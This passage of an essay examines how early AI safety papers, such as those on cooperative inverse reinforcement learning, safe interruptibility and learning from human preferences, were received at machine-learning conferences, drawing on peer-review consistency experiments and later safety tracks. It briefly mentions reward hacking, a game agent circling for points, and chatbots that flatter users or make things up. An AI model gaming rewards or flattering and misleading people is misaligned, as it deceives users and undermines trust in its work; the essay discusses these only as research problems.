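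Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and wanted the field to grow, which makes her word "slowly" somewhat more credible. Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017* gave a different impression, reporting that people who thought the fears of superintelligence exaggerated had "gained more converts" that year, mainly because AI was nowhere near superhuman. Axios offered no figures. Both accounts could be right, because research on stating goals correctly can become respectable while fewer people expect a machine to take over.

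### What the authors and the field gained

The best argument that acceptance mattered is about careers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) urged their colleagues to rely less on "top-tier" conference papers when judging individual researchers. They would have had no reason to do so unless such papers counted for a lot. After 2017, a doctoral student who wanted to study off switches could show a sceptical adviser a paper on them from IJCAI's main track, whereas a student in 2014 could have offered only workshop papers, institute reports and a book by a philosopher.

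Acceptance also gave other researchers definitions they could cite. The EPFL group, for example, took the definition of safe interruptibility from the UAI proceedings and published its own replacement within 18 months, which is how ordinary research topics develop. The group might have found the definition anyway, since it was also available as a preprint, but an unpublished definition would have been harder to present to referees as the starting point.

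The evidence on hiring is weaker. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third that year, and its new staff included Leike. But he joined a research centre partly funded by a 2015 grant, which was made before UAI's decision.

A safety paper could gain recognition without being published at a main conference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose six authors included Amodei and Christiano, listed practical research problems such as reward hacking and safe exploration. It appeared online in June 2016 and was never published at a main conference, but *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a "landmark" and names no other paper in its summary of that year. The summary also attributes the field's move into the mainstream to factors such as an industry partnership and the Obama administration's interest in AI. It lists 2016 as the first year of an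 annual review of alignment papers, written to help donors compare charities. Those donors could value a good preprint as much as a published paper.

This timeline reflects one compiler's choice of events and doesn't try to measure influence. Still, "Concrete Problems" is evidence against the idea that conference acceptance made researchers take safety seriously.

### Nine papers among two thousand

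Four conferences published the main safety papers of these two years:

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAI 2016 | | About 100 | Roughly a third | 1 |
| NIPS 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | 23% | 1 |
| IJCAI 2017 | 2,540 | 660 | 26% | 3 |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 678 | 21% | 4 |

The UAI figure of 100 comes from an online index, ML Anthology's *UAI 2016*, not an official count. The last column includes papers that fail the narrow test for "first", such as the one on human preferences. It leaves out the two theoretical UAI papers, which are not about safety, and the safe exploration paper on Krakovna's list.

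That makes nine papers out of about 2,000. Two of them were in IJCAI's autonomy track, which had asked for papers on risk. A typical NIPS 2016 attendee could have gone the whole week without coming across CIRL.

The small number of acceptances isn't evidence that referees were hostile, because very few people were writing such papers and nobody outside the conferences knows how many they submitted. Nine acceptances out of 12 submissions would be well above the average rate, while nine out of 60 would be below it. Shah and colleagues found no observable bias towards any research area in the papers that NIPS accepted in 2016, but one or two safety papers are too few to reveal a bias in either direction.

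### One paper, two committees

Conference decisions also depend partly on luck. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence measured how much when they chaired the NIPS programme in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They had divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both had the necessary expertise. The authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and the conference took any paper that either committee accepted. Four papers dropped out, which left 166:

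| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. Of the 43 papers that the first committee accepted, the second accepted only 22, or 51%. If the second committee had chosen at random, it would have accepted about 24% of them.

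The same table shows that acceptance does carry some information. The second committee accepted 18% of the papers that the first had rejected, and it was almost three times as likely to accept a paper that the first had accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to differences of opinion. After correcting the scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, they found that half of the remaining variation was specific to the individual reviewer. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 10% of that year's submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reported that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have been different if other people had reviewed the submissions.

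NIPS accepted five of the nine safety papers. If each of the five had a 51% chance with another committee, and the decisions were independent, the chance that all five would get in again is about 3%, but the chance that at least one would is 97%. The 51% is uncertain because the experiment covered only 166 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%. At 38%, the chance that at least one would get in is still 91%. So CIRL's acceptance, after four lukewarm reviews, is by itself weak evidence of the field's standing. It is much less likely that luck alone explains why NIPS accepted any safety papers.

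The 2014 figures may be somewhat too pessimistic for 2016. By then most papers had six reviewers, up from three or a few more, and Shah and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed less in 2016 than in 2015.

High scores also did not predict influence among accepted papers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations for 414 accepted papers (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and found that those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at predicting which of the others would matter. The human preferences paper, which had two unenthusiastic referees, fits this pattern.

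Cortes and Lawrence also warned against putting agreement among reviewers above everything else. If committees are going to make mistakes, some variation in their decisions can prevent them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. Such variation may have helped the safety papers, because a paper on a subject that many reviewers find odd has a better chance when the outcome depends on who reads it than when every committee applies the same prejudice.

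### Safety at the main conferences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer have to submit safety papers under a category made for something else. AAAI introduced a special track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 conference and had one on AI alignment in 2025 and January 2026. ICLR has a subject area that combines alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and effects on society. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) lists safety among the social and economic aspects of machine learning, and ICML lists it under trustworthy machine learning.

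The conferences have grown much larger. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, almost eight times as many papers as in 2017. At the 2017 rate of four safety papers in 678, about 31 of those would have been on safety. NeurIPS now publishes far more than that on the alignment of language models alone.

The count would depend on which papers qualify. A paper that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may have "alignment" in its title even if it has nothing to do with whether people could lose control of AI. ICLR's subject area groups such a paper with work on biased hiring software and on privacy. Under the narrow test, which counts only papers that state a long-term motivation, the number would be much smaller. The new categories show that organisers expect many submissions on safety and can find reviewers for them. Like acceptance in 2016, they don't show what reviewers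 think about the risk of catastrophe.

### Early papers or more capable systems

Of the early papers, the preferences paper is the most likely to have caused some of this growth. Much current alignment research is aimed at improving, replacing or breaking RLHF, which grew out of that paper's method. The others contributed mostly definitions and problems, which smaller groups of researchers still work on.

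But the method attracted few people until there were systems worth using it on, and Christiano's 2017 language-model prototype wasn't one. In 2016, the closest things researchers had to failures they could study were a video-game boat that went in circles and a hypothetical warehouse robot. ChatGPT, released five years after the preferences paper, gave millions of people a model that could help them, flatter them or make things up. Researchers could then study failures on their own computers, and companies had a commercial reason to fund the work.

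The dates fit this explanation only roughly. AAAI invited papers for its track on safe and robust AI in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so the organisers must already have seen a need. Language models had been improving quickly for several years, and work on robustness had a long history that owed little to the 2016 papers. The track with "alignment" in its name came two years later. On balance, more capable systems probably caused most of the growth in numbers, and the early papers had more influence on which methods and terms researchers use.

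The acceptances influenced later work less than the papers themselves did. If NIPS had rejected the preferences paper, its authors would still have had the preprint, the code and their jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI would probably have gone on to train language models in much the same way. Rejection would have hurt university researchers more. A company can pay people to pursue an idea that no conference will publish, but a doctoral student in Berkeley or Lausanne would have found it hard to build a thesis on such an idea.
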